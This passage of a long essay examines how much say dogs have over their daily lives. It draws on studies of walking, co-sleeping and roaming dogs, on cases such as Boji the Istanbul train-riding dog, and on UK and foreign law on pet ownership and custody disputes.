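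Local custom probably has a large effect on how much owners walk their dogs. *How might we increase physical activity through dog walking?* reports that dog walkers in earlier studies walked their dogs for a median of 160 minutes a week, over four walks. Those in the later Cheshire survey did so for 248 minutes a week. Most of the earlier research came from North America and Australia, and Westgarth and colleagues note that people in the United Kingdom expect owners to walk their dogs daily. It seems unlikely that the difference arises because dogs in Cheshire want more walks than dogs elsewhere.

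### The walk as a negotiation

Interviews show in more detail how owners make these decisions. In *(Just) a walk with the dog?*, Fletcher and Platt (2018) interviewed 12 dog walkers in northern England about their routines. Harriet took her dog Zak out twice a day because she had read that this was the recommended number, a rule that didn't depend on what Zak wanted.

He might have had more effect on where they went. The interviewees often chose the time, length and place of a walk according to what they thought their dog liked. Andrea took Flora, an English setter, to the moors, where she could chase birds. When Flora went out of sight and Andrea whistled for her, Andrea's husband would tell her to leave the dog alone because "this is her time". Ray was more cautious with Gilly, a lurcher that killed rabbits, and generally kept her on a lead.

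Fletcher and Platt conclude that people and dogs negotiate power on a walk, but they acknowledge that dogs normally depend on people to start one and run free only when their owners allow it. Their evidence comes entirely from people they knew through walking their own dogs. Owners who seldom walk their dogs would probably have less to say about where their dogs like to go.

The lead might provide some evidence of how the dog wants the walk to go. Fletcher and Platt borrow an idea from the anthropologists Ingold and Vergunst, who take a slack lead as a sign that the person and the dog are adjusting their steps to each other. A tight lead shows they have different ideas about how the walk should go.

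A tight lead is better evidence of conflict than a slack lead is of agreement. A dog that strains towards a hedge almost certainly wants to go there. But trainers teach dogs not to pull, and a dog may also have learned that pulling doesn't work, so a slack lead can mean obedience or resignation. The imaginary dog from earlier, who walks the same route every day, might have a slack lead all her life. An owner could learn more by stopping at a junction, leaving the lead loose and following whichever way the dog goes.

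*Posthuman Community in the Edgelands* draws on interviews with 52 dog walkers in London and Leicestershire and on a year of field notes. Most of the dogs had some influence over the route or length of a walk, but only a minority decided where and when to go. One owner changed her route because, as she put it, her dog "wanted to see her mates". A couple took their dog to the seaside and walked for hours, but when they got home he still wanted to go to his usual place.

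One London dog regularly refused to walk at all. When friends brought a little boy who was desperate to walk with her, she went round the car park and got back into the car. Her owners had stopped planning things they knew she disliked. This is unusually good evidence of a meaningful choice, because the dog could have had a walk, turned it down and got her way. Her refusal worked because her owners didn't drag her out again. When dogs in the same research did something their owners would not accept, such as confronting a goose on an island, the owners resorted to a stern voice, food, toys or the lead.

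### When a dog makes walks difficult

A badly behaved dog may change its owner's life more than an easy one does. In *A walk with "that wild dog of yours"*, O'Hare (2024) combines interviews with eight owners of difficult dogs with four years of notes about his own dog Tommy, a Jack Russell terrier who was aggressive towards other dogs.

These owners cut walks short, took detours or stayed at home. Some went out very early or late at night, and one looked forward to winter because fewer people would be about. One walked in a cemetery, where the gravestones kept dogs from seeing each other. O'Hare himself welcomed rain. He avoided alleys and canal paths, where there was no room to turn aside, and let Tommy off the lead only on a remote beach in the north of Scotland.

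The owners had less company as a result. They avoided cafés and parks that welcomed dogs, and other walkers crossed the road to avoid them. But some made friends with people whose dogs were just as difficult, and a few enjoyed discovering places they would never otherwise have visited.

The owners' accounts can't show whether the dogs got what they wanted, and for most of these decisions it didn't matter. An empty beach suited Tommy very well if he barked because he wanted other dogs to go away, but if he wanted to reach them, O'Hare's detours frustrated him every day. His behaviour was the reason for the new route, but he didn't choose it. O'Hare describes the owners as changing their routines to keep control of the walk and limit what the dog could do.

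These households were also unusual, so they show how much a dog can change a person's routine but not how much most dogs do. O'Hare met several of the owners through training programmes for dogs that react badly to others, and all of them said their dog's behaviour affected their social lives.

### Who wakes whom

People and dogs who share a bedroom may disturb each other. *Human-Animal Co-Sleeping* (Hoffman, Browne and Smith, 2020) used movement sensors to track 12 women and their dogs over a total of 124 nights on which the dog stayed on the bed. A woman lying still had about a 7% chance of moving in the minute after her dog moved, compared with 2% if the dog had been still. A woman's movement had a smaller relative effect on her dog, raising its chance of moving from about 6% to 13%.

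Li, Nagendran and colleagues (2026), in *Who is disrupting whom?*, found nearly the reverse. They recorded 25 people and their huskies or malamutes for about four weeks and could analyse 36 person-dog pairs. In 22 pairs, the person and dog tended to move within a few minutes of each other. The person usually moved first in ten of these pairs, the dog usually moved first in four, and the two moved within the same minute in the other eight.

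The results may conflict because the sleeping arrangements differed. The women in the first study shared their beds only with a dog, whereas most people in the second shared theirs with another person, and only four always had a dog there too. The two teams also measured movement differently. Li and colleagues counted any recorded dog movement as activity, even a twitching paw, while Hoffman and colleagues set a higher threshold. Both samples were too small to reveal much about households in general.

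The one that moves first also hasn't necessarily caused the other to move. A fox outside might wake the dog and, a minute later, its owner. Even when the dog does wake its owner, it may only have rolled over. A dog that stands by the bed and whines is trying to get its owner up, but a movement sensor records both this dog and the one that rolled over as active.

People's recollections give a rough idea of how often their dogs wake them. The women in the 2020 study rarely reported that their dog had disturbed them. In the later study, 14 of the 25 people said their dogs never woke them at night, nine said once or twice, and two said more often. Li and colleagues found no sign that people slept less when a dog was on the bed. But everyone in their sample had a dog, so they could not test whether people sleep better without one.

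### What happened when the clocks changed

Putting the clocks back is a better test of whether the dog or the owner adjusts to the other's schedule. People's timetables move by an hour overnight, and owners can't explain the change to their dogs. A dog used to breakfast at seven will be ready for it at six by the new time.

Nagendran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of Daylight Saving Time on dog activity*, first studied 25 sled dogs in an Ontario kennel, where handlers always arrived at 7:30. On the first morning after the clocks changed, the handlers came an hour later than the dogs were used to, and the dogs were three times as active as usual in the hour before the handlers arrived. By the next morning the dogs had adjusted to the handlers' new schedule, and their activity had returned to about its normal level.

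Household dogs might have more success at waking people, since they can whine outside a bedroom, so Nagendran and colleagues also studied 29 pairs of owners and dogs. If the dogs had been getting their owners up, the owners should have risen about an hour earlier by the new clock. On the Sunday the clocks changed, they got up at 8:10 on average, compared with 7:52 in the days before, a difference that could easily be chance. The dogs' activity around that time did not change. The team saw no sign that the dogs dictated when people woke.

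This is reasonable evidence against dogs acting as strict alarm clocks, but on Monday the owners got up at 6:54, almost exactly an hour earlier than before the change. The researchers attribute this to the working week, although the days before the change had included workdays too. The owners might have been woken by their dogs or by their own body clocks, which were also running an hour early. Testing people without dogs on the same dates would help separate these explanations.

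The sled dogs provide clearer evidence, but they lived under a much stricter timetable than most pets. Griss and colleagues found something similar in ordinary homes, where family dogs' activity matched their owners' more closely than roaming dogs' activity did. People probably set most of the timetable, although a shared pattern alone doesn't show who follows whom.

### Influence and authority

A baby can change a household more than any dog can. Its parents sleep when it sleeps, give up evenings out and may move to a bigger home. But they still decide where the cot goes, when the baby starts nursery and who may babysit. The baby has great influence over what others do, but it has no authority, which is the power to settle a question and change the rule for next time.

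Dogs are in much the same position. Tommy could prompt O'Hare to travel to the far north of Scotland, but O'Hare decided whether to unclip the lead there. The person holds most of the directive power that Healey and Pepper describe, even when the dog is the reason for using it.

The 2005 questionnaires show how much owners restricted their dogs' movements. Owners kept 228 of the 276 dogs in a secure area and let only three roam freely. Another 11 were not confined but generally stayed at home, which is better evidence that they wanted to be there than a confined dog's presence would be. On walks, about one dog in seven stayed on the lead the whole time.

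A dog with no authority still has some power, because it can often refuse to take part and some activities cannot go ahead without it. Asking who starts an event, who can stop it and who can change the rule gives a fuller picture than asking who is in charge.

### One day in an invented household

Suppose that Ruth lives with her teenage son Callum and a collie cross named Moss. On an ordinary weekday, their routine might look like this:

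| Time | Event | Who starts it | Who can veto it | Who can change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:40 | Moss whines and Ruth lets him into the garden | Moss | Ruth, by staying in bed | Ruth |
| 7:00 | Breakfast | Ruth | Ruth, or Moss by leaving it | Ruth |
| 7:30 | Walk on the lead | Ruth | Ruth, or Moss if she gives in when he stops | Ruth, within her working hours |
| 7:45 | Detour to the river | Moss, by pulling | Ruth | Ruth |
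| 9:00 | Moss stays at home alone | Ruth | Ruth, if she can miss work | Ruth and her employer |
| 16:00 | Ball game | Moss, by dropping the ball on Callum's foot | Callum or Moss | Callum and Ruth |
| 18:00 | Nail clipping | Ruth | Ruth, or Moss if she stops when he pulls away | Ruth |
| 20:00 | Moss gets on the sofa | Moss | Ruth or Callum, by sending him off | Ruth |
| 22:30 | Moss goes to bed in the kitchen | Ruth | Ruth | Ruth |

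Moss starts four of the nine events, but he can't change any of the rules. His veto is strongest when an event needs his cooperation, since nobody can make him chase a ball or enjoy his breakfast. It is weakest when Ruth can use a lead or hold his paw, because it then works only if she chooses to respect it.

Moss also spends seven hours alone in the middle of the day. That is probably the decision that affects him most, and he has no part in it. Ruth's choice is limited too, because her employer expects her at nine, so an owner can have authority over a dog but very little control over the timetable they share.

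Suppose Moss starts whining at 6:20, and after a month Ruth gives in and sets her alarm for 6:15. He has changed the routine in a way she would never have chosen. But she could fit a dog flap or move his bed out of earshot, and he could not stop her. If the flap ended the whining, he had probably wanted the garden. If he kept whining beside the open flap, he may have wanted breakfast or company, and moving his bed would leave him with less of what he wanted.

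Ruth could also decide to let Moss pick the way at every junction on Saturdays. He makes meaningful choices about the route if the paths lead to different places, he goes where he wants, and Ruth follows and lets him turn back. He doesn't need authority over the household to make these choices, but he needs Ruth to keep to the arrangement, since she can pick the way herself on a Saturday when she is in a hurry.

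## Studies of dogs that roam freely and use streets, ferries and trains

An owner who always decides when to walk the dog can't learn when it would choose to go out. Roaming dogs give some idea, because they can set off and come home when they like. Some also cross busy roads or ride public transport, which raises the question of how much they understand about where they are going.

### How dogs spend a day without a timetable

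Griss and colleagues put activity trackers on the collars of 126 dogs: 58 in Guatemala, 37 in Indonesia and 31 in Switzerland, where 20 were family dogs and 11 were farm dogs. All had owners, but the Guatemalan, Indonesian and farm dogs roamed at least part of the time. Twenty trackers failed and one dog died, which left 105 usable records, each covering two to seven days.

All three roaming groups had two peaks of activity a day. The Guatemalan dogs were most active at about 7:00 and again between 18:00 and 19:00, the Indonesian dogs at about 6:00 and 17:00, and the farm dogs at about 9:00 and 17:00. Only nine of the 20 family dogs had two peaks. Another nine had one, and two varied from day to day. Nine of the family dogs had a later morning peak at weekends, which showed their owners' influence.

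The groups also divided their time differently:

| Group | Hours resting | Hours of moderate activity | Hours of high activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss family dogs | 14.1 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Swiss farm dogs | 13.4 | 9.2 | 1.4 |
| Indonesian roaming dogs | 10.8 | 11.2 | 2.0 |
| Guatemalan roaming dogs | 11.3 | 11.3 | 1.4 |

After adjusting for age and body condition, the researchers found that the family dogs moved more overall than the Guatemalan dogs and about as much as the Indonesian ones. More of the family dogs' movement was running and playing, and they rested for longer.

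These pets were probably unusually active, though. Their owners were volunteers whom the researchers met through veterinary practices, and people who seldom walk their dogs may not have volunteered. The family dogs scored about 15% above the tracker manufacturer's average for Swiss dogs, which the manufacturer ranks as the most active in the world.

Griss and colleagues think dogs prefer the pattern of two peaks in activity, since it appeared on three continents and also occurs in wolves and foxes. But the weather was warm at every site, and the dogs may have rested at midday to avoid the heat. People also matter, since earlier research in India found that roaming dogs were busiest when the streets were. The two dogs in each of the five pairs of roaming dogs that shared a household also kept very similar hours, so they may have been following their owners or each other.

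A dog that gets up at six because the air is cool and food is available is still choosing when to get up. A dog in a Basel flat, with regular meals and a cool floor, might not keep the same hours if it could. The roaming dogs also may not have wanted less rest. They typically slept in unfenced yards, where noise may have woken them, and an older Australian study found that dogs slept most at night when they were indoors. Tracking the same pets before and after their owners fitted a dog flap would better test when pets like to be active.

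### Crossing the road in Concepción

A tracker of this kind doesn't record where a dog goes or whom it meets. To find that out, the geographer Capellà Miternique followed dogs on foot in Concepción, Chile's second-largest city, where he had lived for ten years. He spent one week around Plaza Perú, a central square near a university, and another in a suburb, keeping five to ten metres behind particular dogs all day. *Coexistence of Diversified Dog Socialities and Territorialities in the City of Concepción* (Capellà Miternique and Gaunet, 2020) reports what he saw.

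He counted 103 dogs in one square kilometre around the square and sorted them into eight types by their relationship to people. Seventy were pets on leads or guard dogs. Fifteen lived in small packs that were relaxed around people. Ten belonged to two packs that barked at and bit passers-by, and four lived alone in the woods. The other four were a beggar's dog, an abandoned dog and two pets that wandered all day.

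The relaxed packs fitted their days around people's habits. In the morning they searched the campus, where students brought snacks. In the afternoon they tried the café terraces, and at night they slept in the square. On Sundays, when there were no students, they stayed away from the university.

These dogs crossed at least eight to ten streets a day. Some crossed anywhere, but Capellà Miternique often saw dogs using crosswalks, alone or with other dogs, and sometimes behind a group of pedestrians. One of the wandering pets, Cachupín, looked left and then right before he crossed. The other, an old basset hound, walked slowly in the road, close to the pavement, and drivers went round him.

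Capellà Miternique and Gaunet think the dogs learned to use crosswalks by watching or following people. That is plausible, but they don't report how often the dogs crossed at crosswalks and elsewhere. A dog that keeps to the pavement will reach many crosswalks without looking for them. The evidence also comes from two weeks of fieldwork by one observer, who already knew some of the dogs and wrote some of his notes afterwards. Dogs that cross badly are also less likely to survive long enough to be studied.

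One of these dogs, Cachupín, had an owner, whose phone number was on his collar, but he roamed over several square kilometres and spent time with the people and dogs he liked. He reportedly set off for the university when its bell rang at midday, because more students would be around to feed him.

He could live like this partly because people let him. Drivers avoided dogs, pedestrians stepped round them, and students let them sleep in classrooms when it was cold. A dog with the same habits might be killed in a city with less patient drivers.

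### Boji, the dog who rode Istanbul's trains

Boji, a street dog in Istanbul, became famous in 2021 for riding ferries, buses, trams and metro trains. He was part Kangal, a large Turkish sheepdog. People named him after the Turkish word for a bogie, the wheeled frame under a railway carriage, because he liked to sleep above one.

On 18 August 2021, city staff took Boji to a municipal shelter for a check-up and microchipped him. According to Milliyet (2021), they discovered that the city had already neutered him and returned him to the street. Duvar English's *Istanbul mayor announces media star stray dog ‘Boji’ adopted by Koç family* reports that he was neutered after he was microchipped. In both accounts, Boji had no say in whether he would breed, even though he roamed freely.

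Staff then followed his journeys on a phone app. Reports differ slightly on the usual claim that he visited 29 stations and covered 30 kilometres every day. bianet's *Urban dog Boji travels on İstanbul’s public transport system* gives 29 stations and at least 30 kilometres for a single day, while Cyprus Mail gives at least 29 stations and up to 30 kilometres a day. The figures may describe one busy day better than an average one.

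Aylin Erol of Metro Istanbul, the metro operator, said that Boji knew where to get out and that "it's like he has a purpose". But the route reported in Milliyet doesn't look much like a commute. He rode from Göztepe to Kartal and on to Tavşantepe, where he got off and rested. He then took the train back to Bostancı and was last reported near Göztepe, where he had started.

Boji may simply have liked riding. The photographer Chris McGrath, who spent a day with him, told CNN that Boji wanted to board every bus or van he passed, according to GOOD's summary of the interview. He usually sat over the wheels and ignored people who called him. Daily Sabah reported a vet's account that staff at the shelter struggled to get Boji out of their cars, so they began driving him around the grounds. These drives had no destination, so they are the best evidence that he wanted the ride itself. He may also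 have wanted the company, since the vet thought he was more at ease with humans than with other animals.

Boji's rides seem to have met all four conditions for a meaningful choice: riding differed from staying on the platform, he boarded because he liked riding, boarding got him a ride, and people generally let him get off again.

Boji's life on the trains ended within months. On 19 November 2021, a man took excrement from his pocket and left it on a tram seat. Supporters of the national government blamed Boji to attack the city government, which the opposition ran, as İdil reported in *Dog poop politicized in Turkey*. The next day, the city released security footage that cleared the dog. Its spokesman later announced that Boji would go to a new owner because of "safety concerns".

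On 11 January 2022 Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, announced that the businessman Ömer Koç had adopted Boji. Hürriyet Daily News' *Istanbul’s beloved stray dog adopted by businessman* quotes a promise of a sheltered home where Boji could run about as he pleased, away from people who wanted to harm him. Daily Sabah's *Istanbul's famous commuter dog Boji finds new home* (2022) reports that he had recently been spending his days in the city's shelter during the cold weather, so he was not riding trains all day by the time he was adopted.

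The city had good reason to worry, because someone willing to frame a dog might also hurt one. But none of these reports mentions any attempt to find out what Boji wanted, such as letting him visit Koç's home to see whether he tried to leave. Running freely in private grounds was also different from how he had spent his days. The Brazilian columnist Ackel (2026) writes in *O cachorro turco que foi acusado injustamente* that Boji has since died and the city has honoured him.

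### Moscow's metro dogs

Moscow's metro dogs are even better known as commuters. In the Cayman Compass article *It's a dog's life*, Andrei Poyarkov and Alexei Vereshchagin, two zoologists who studied the city's strays, say that in Soviet times the dogs mostly foraged through rubbish in industrial areas and kept their distance from people. As food kiosks spread and factories closed, the dogs began to beg. Vereshchagin says one of their main tactics was to lie in a crowded metro passage until somebody threw them something.

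Most of the dogs living in Moscow's metro stations apparently never rode a train. *The Dogs Who Ride Trains* (The Dish, 2010) quotes a 2010 article by Susanne Sternthal in which the animal behaviour specialist Andrei Neuronov estimated that about 500 strays lived in the stations, especially in the colder months, but that only about 20 had learned to ride the trains. A 2006 census had put the city's stray population at about 26,000, so fewer than one stray in a thousand rode the trains.

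According to City Monitor, Neuronov divided metro dogs into those that lived there without travelling, those that rode short distances to save walking, and those that rode back and forth all day, begging for treats and attention. Only the dogs that rode to save walking were using the train as transport.

Neuronov thought that dogs knew their station by its smell, the announcer's voice and the time since they had boarded. Any of these cues could work, but they occur together on an ordinary journey, so watching a dog get off at the right stop can't show which one it used. An experimenter would have to separate them, perhaps by playing the wrong station name in a nearly empty carriage.

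Stray dogs sometimes waited for the green signal at traffic lights, and researchers suggested that they recognised the shape or position of the walking man. But a dog standing among pedestrians could simply move when they did.

People's fondness for these dogs may also have biased the evidence. In the anthropological study *MetroDogs*, Lemon (2015) examines claims that the dogs have evolved a unique sentience and connects these claims with Soviet-era ideals of compassion. A passenger who likes the idea of a commuting dog will probably remember one that got off confidently at its stop and forget one that slept until the end of the line.

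The dogs' travels also depended on whether staff let them in. In Sternthal's Financial Times article, Neuronov says the metro dog appeared "for the simple reason that it was permitted to enter". City Monitor reports that a later director of the metro was less tolerant of the dogs, and that guards had orders to wave them away.

### Why a dog might board a train

The clearest case of a dog riding to a destination is that of Eclipse, a household dog in Seattle. Eclipse, a cross between a black Labrador and a bullmastiff, regularly took the bus with her owner, Jeff Young, to a dog park three or four stops away. One day the bus came while Young was still smoking a cigarette, and she got on without him. According to OPB's *Eclipse the dog, known for riding the bus in Seattle alone* (2022), she was commuting regularly within weeks, and fellow passengers thought she recognised her stop by looking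 out of the window.

Eclipse almost certainly wanted to reach the park. But she had learned the route with Young, so she could have been repeating a sequence that always ended well, without planning how to get there. Planning and habit produce the same behaviour until something goes wrong. If roadworks had sent the bus down another street, a dog that was planning might have got off nearby and walked.

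Several other explanations are possible, and each predicts something different:

| Explanation | What would support it | Best evidence in these cases |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The dog finds a new way to the same place when its usual route is closed | None of the reports describes such a test |
| Habit | The dog repeats the trip even when it no longer wants what is at the end | Eclipse learned her route with her owner |
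| Following people | The dog crosses or boards when people do, even at a bad moment | Dogs in Concepción and Moscow crossed with pedestrians |
| Warmth | The dog uses stations less in mild weather | More dogs lived in Moscow's stations in the colder months |
| Food | The dog changes its route when the food moves | Concepción's packs avoided the campus on Sundays |
| Liking the ride | The dog keeps boarding vehicles that take it nowhere | Boji would not leave the shelter's cars |

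More than one explanation can apply to the same dog. A stray might enter a station to get warm, follow a crowd into a carriage, find that passengers feed it, and be riding out of habit a year later. Some dogs used crosswalks alone, which habit can explain but following people can't. The cases so far can be explained without planning, but they don't rule it out.

A dog can choose without planning. If it goes down into the metro because the street is freezing, it has picked the warmer of two places and got what it wanted. It is less clear that a dog is choosing when it follows the crowd, for the same reason as when a dog follows its owner to the smaller plate of food. The dog may want to be with the people it follows, or it may be moving with them without caring where they go.

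### What makes a roaming dog follow a stranger

In *Dog–Stranger Interactions Can Facilitate Canine Incursion into Wilderness*, Rojas-Troncoso, Gómez-Silva and colleagues (2025) tested what attracts roaming dogs to people. They studied 129 free-ranging dogs, some owned and some stray, in three villages in southern Chile. An experimenter first stood near a dog for 30 seconds without interacting, to see how sociable it was. The experimenter then spoke to it, touched it, gave it food or did none of these. The dog got each stimulus twice, for ten seconds each time. When the experimenter walked away, the team measured how far the dog followed, up to 600 metres. They tested each dog up to three times over five days.

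Food made dogs more likely to follow, but the researchers report no such effect for voice or touch. Dogs also followed more if they had behaved sociably towards people or had other dogs with them, and young dogs followed more than older ones. The presence of an owner made no detectable difference.

Unlike a pet on a lead, these dogs could stop or turn back at any point, so the distance they walked is fairly good evidence of how much they wanted to go along. It is weaker evidence of how much they value affection. Ten seconds of touch from a stranger may mean little to a dog, and laboratory tests found that even pets' interest in petting depended on where they were and who was petting them. Food also gives a dog a reason to keep following, because there might be more.

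Roaming dogs sometimes follow strangers a long way. *Are Tourists Facilitators of the Movement of Free-Ranging Dogs?* surveyed visitors to Puerto Williams, in the far south of Chile. Twenty-six of 79 respondents said that dogs had followed them on their hikes. Of the 20 who reported how long the dogs stayed, three said several days. Using automatic cameras, the researchers also identified 32 dogs, about a quarter of the town's free-ranging population.

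The researchers assumed that these hikers had not packed extra food for a dog. If so, the dogs may have been attracted partly by the outing or the company, although the hikers could easily have shared their own food.

Food also strongly affects where roaming dogs live. *The Influence of Community Feeders and Commercial Food Outlets* used repeated photographs to identify individual dogs and found that they gathered near sources of food, particularly local people who fed them. A roaming dog can choose among these people and leave one who treats it badly, whereas a household dog usually has only its owners to feed it.

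### What roaming costs

Freedom to roam can be dangerous. Griss and colleagues describe roaming populations as generally having high death rates and often short lives, but their study was too brief to measure either. One of the 58 dogs they studied in Guatemala died while wearing a tracker, for a reason unrelated to the research. One death in about three and a half days is consistent with an annual death rate anywhere from under 5% to nearly 100%.

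The roaming dogs were younger and thinner on average than the Swiss family dogs. The Indonesian dogs averaged 15 months old, and the oldest was five years. The Guatemalan dogs averaged 29 months. The Swiss dogs averaged 53 months, though the researchers had set out to exclude Swiss dogs over ten years or under four months old. On a scale from 1 (very thin) to 5 (obese), where 3 is ideal, the Indonesian dogs averaged 2.3, the Guatemalan dogs 2.7 and the family dogs 2.9.

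Roaming alone doesn't explain all of this. Few of these dogs had been neutered, and a population with many puppies will be young on average even if adults live quite long. Owners kept five of the 27 Indonesian dogs for meat, which can shorten a dog's life whether or not it roams. The 11 Swiss farm dogs also roamed, yet they averaged almost five years old and were slightly heavier than ideal. The sample is small, but it fits the idea that the danger of roaming depends heavily on the place. Measuring that danger properly would require following roaming and confined dogs in the same town for several years and recording every injury and death.

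Capellà Miternique and Gaunet attribute the short lives of Concepción's strays to accidents, illness and occasional violence. One stray, Snoopy, settled on a suburban street in about 2011 and almost never left it. Several households fed him, and he walked children and elderly people to the bus stop. In 2013 a woman on the street poisoned him, apparently because she detested her neighbours and knew they loved him.

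Letting dogs roam can also harm people and other animals. A pack of strays killed a 55-year-old man in a Moscow park, and dogs that follow hikers into the wilderness may disturb wildlife there. Such dangers add to demands to remove street dogs. New Lines Magazine reports that in Turkey, President Erdoğan told city officials to round up strays after a child was injured in 2021.

Keeping a dog away from traffic prevents serious harm, and even Wilcox's defence of liberty allows an owner to do so. But the danger of traffic does not justify deciding everything else about the dog's day.

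## Laws and court cases on what owners may decide and whether a dog's wishes count

The law normally lets owners decide nearly everything about a dog's day. Most legal systems treat dogs as property and limit what owners may do to them, but these limits do not give dogs a say.

A law can protect a dog's welfare (its health, comfort and freedom from suffering), its relationships with particular people and animals, or its decisions, meaning what it chooses or refuses. Suppose a man sells his healthy dog to a kind stranger in another town. The dog may eat and sleep as well as before, but it has lost everyone it knew, and it might have run home if it could. A law that protected only welfare would provide no grounds for stopping the sale.

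### What an owner may do

In England and Wales a dog is a chattel, or movable possession. Its owner may sell it, give it away, take it to live elsewhere or have it neutered without showing that this is good for the dog. Healey and Pepper point out that owners also control when a pet can urinate, whether it raises its young and whether it gets medical treatment.

The *Animal Welfare Act 2006* sets limits on this power. Under section 9, anyone responsible for an animal commits an offence by failing to take reasonable steps to meet its needs "to the extent required by good practice". The Act lists five needs:

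- a suitable environment
- a suitable diet
- being able to show normal behaviour patterns
- living with other animals, or apart from them, if the animal needs to
- protection from pain, suffering, injury and disease

Other sections ban most mutilations, though vets may still neuter dogs, and make it illegal to cause unnecessary suffering. An owner therefore can't lawfully leave a dog's painful ear infection untreated, even though the dog is their property.

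Section 9 does not apply to killing an animal "in an appropriate and humane manner". An owner going on holiday may ask a vet to put down a healthy dog. Regan's theory condemns this kind of killing. The vet may refuse, but neither would break section 9 by going ahead.

The need to show normal behaviour comes closest to protecting a dog's decisions, but an owner can meet it while choosing when and where the dog runs, digs and sniffs. The imaginary dog's owner would probably satisfy section 9 because the dog gets a walk every day, although a prosecutor could argue that a short lead on a fixed route prevents normal exploring.

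The Act also does little to protect a dog's relationships. It covers the need to live with other animals, but none of the five needs concerns a bond with a person. The man who sold his dog to a stranger would have met all five if the new home was a good one.

### When the law overrides the owner

The *Dangerous Dogs Act 1991* takes some decisions away from owners, but its purpose is not to let dogs make them. Section 1 covers pit bull terriers, Japanese tosas and other types that the government adds by order, most recently the XL Bully. Nobody may breed, sell or give away such a dog, or take it out in public without a muzzle and lead. People can keep one only under an exemption, whose conditions include neutering.

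The rules in the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 apply to placid and savage pit bulls alike. An article with the same title in the UK Journal of Animal Law (2021) reports criticism that the Act unfairly treats whole breeds as dangerous. It quotes Lord Houghton, who told the House of Lords that the Act was among the "most outrageous ever passed in Parliament".

An individual dog's behaviour matters more once its owner is convicted. According to the Sentencing Council's *Destruction and contingent destruction order*, a court must order a banned dog, or one that injured someone while dangerously out of control, to be destroyed unless it is satisfied that the dog would not endanger the public. To decide this, the court must consider the dog's temperament and past behaviour, and whether its owner is fit to be in charge of it. The court can also make a contingent order, which spares the dog if the owner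 meets certain conditions.

So a dog's actions can determine whether a court orders it killed, but they count only as evidence of how dangerous it is. A dog that growled at a child, backed away and finally bit may have been refusing the child's attention for ten minutes. The court might consider that when judging the dog's temperament, but nobody had a legal duty to respect the dog's refusal.

Local councils can also restrict dogs. Healey and Pepper give the example of Public Spaces Protection Orders, which can keep dogs out of children's play areas. These orders bind owners, but they limit where a dog can go, no matter how well it behaves.

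The European Union's planned regulation on dogs and cats is mainly about welfare. The European Commission proposed it in December 2023, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, subject to formal approval by both sides. Most of the agreed rules apply to breeders, sellers and shelters. The rules restrict inbreeding and breeding for extreme physical features, and require microchips and registration, eventually for ordinary pets too.

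Such rules could spare many dogs a painful life, and registration could help a lost dog return to its family. They would not give a pet dog any more say over its day. A microchip also makes it easier to establish who owns the dog and can therefore make decisions for it.

### The golden retriever in FI v DO

When a couple separate, a court may have to decide where a dog lives. English courts do this under the same power to transfer property that they use for cars and furniture, and they have very little guidance on how to use it. In RK v RK in 2011, a High Court judge declined in one sentence to make an order about one dog because the husband had been the main carer for the couple's dogs.

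District Judge Crisp decided FI v DO in Manchester in December 2024. Financial Remedies Journal's *FI v DO [2024] EWFC 384 (B)* summarises the dispute, in which a husband and wife both wanted N, the family's golden retriever. The husband said he had paid the whole £1,200 for the dog in cash. The wife said he had paid £600, she had paid £280, and their daughter had contributed £320 of birthday money. The judge believed the wife but considered the purchase irrelevant.

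The husband also said that N was his disability support dog, but the judge found that he had registered her as one only in February 2024, to help his claim. *Flo, FI v DO and the Future*, a barrister's article on the case, reports that a month earlier he had asked for N or shared care of her, plus £39,600 for the litters she would not have. That would buy 33 puppies at the price the family paid for N. He was treating her fertility as income, as owners of breeding animals have always been able to do.

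On 12 December 2022, about a month after the separation, the wife's mother was walking N when the husband took the dog. He said N had been running free and was happy to go with him, while the wife said he dragged N and hurt her paws. The judge found that he had taken N by force. The husband accepted that N had then run back to the family home, where his wife lived, and suggested that N had not recognised him at first.

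The judge took the run home as a sign that N thought of the house as a safe place where she belonged. The judge held that who had bought the dog mattered less than "who the dog sees as her carer". She left N with the wife, who had cared for the dog alone for 18 months, understood dogs and put N's interests first. The judge also thought a move would upset both the dog and the children.

When N ran home, she evidently preferred going there to staying with a man who had just seized her. But her run is weak evidence that she preferred the wife to the husband. Many dogs would run from someone who grabbed them, and many would run to a familiar house whoever was in it. If the husband had kept the house and the wife had moved out, N might have run to him. The run also happened too early to show any attachment she formed during the 18 months.

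The judge did not need to rely much on the run, because her other reasons all favoured the wife. Still, it is striking that she considered the dog's own movements at all, since nothing similar would come up in a dispute over furniture.

### Whether the case changed the law

Lawyers disagree about what the decision means. *Horse & Hound* quotes two, Bradley and Assaad, who deny that it was a turning point. They think the judge referred to N's care and home because these helped to settle who owned her, and they conclude that "Pets remain chattels and the test is ownership".

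They are right that N was a chattel, but ownership alone does not explain the result. The judge found that the family had bought N jointly but said that this didn't matter. She had the power to transfer N to either spouse, and she chose between them largely by looking at the dog's care.

Other judges don't have to follow her decision. Under guidance from February 2025, lawyers cannot cite FI v DO as an authority, according to *Flo, FI v DO and the Future*. They can still cite RK v RK, but it concerns who looked after the dogs and does not mention what the dogs did or wanted.

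The judge remarked that the questions about N's welfare and shared care had made the hearing sound like a case about children. In a disputed children's case, however, the Children Act 1989 requires an English court to consider the child's wishes and feelings in light of the child's age and understanding. A court dividing property has no such duty towards a dog, so although this judge thought N's wishes were relevant, another judge could ignore them.

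### What separation laws elsewhere require

Several other places have given judges specific instructions about pets. New Law Journal's *What to do about FIDO?* (2025) identifies Alaska as the first American state to require courts to consider an animal's well-being in a divorce. California, Spain, British Columbia and Australia followed with their own rules.

| Place and start date | What the text mentions about welfare | What it mentions about bonds | Can a court order the couple to share? |
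|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska, 2017 | The animal's well-being | Nothing | Yes |
| California, 2019 | Its care, including food, water, veterinary treatment, shelter and protection from cruelty | Nothing | Yes |
| Spain, Law 17/2021, in force 2022 | Its welfare | Nothing specific, though the interests of family members count | Yes |
| British Columbia, 2024 | Past care, cruelty, and each spouse's willingness and ability to meet its basic needs | A child's relationship with it | No |
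| Australia, 2025 | Past care, cruelty, and each party's ability to look after it | A party's or child's attachment to it | No |

All five address welfare in some way, but California's definition mainly lists material needs. A judge there could give a dog to the spouse with the better garden and vet without considering which spouse the dog follows from room to room. The definition is not exhaustive, so the judge could also consider that, but the text doesn't require it.

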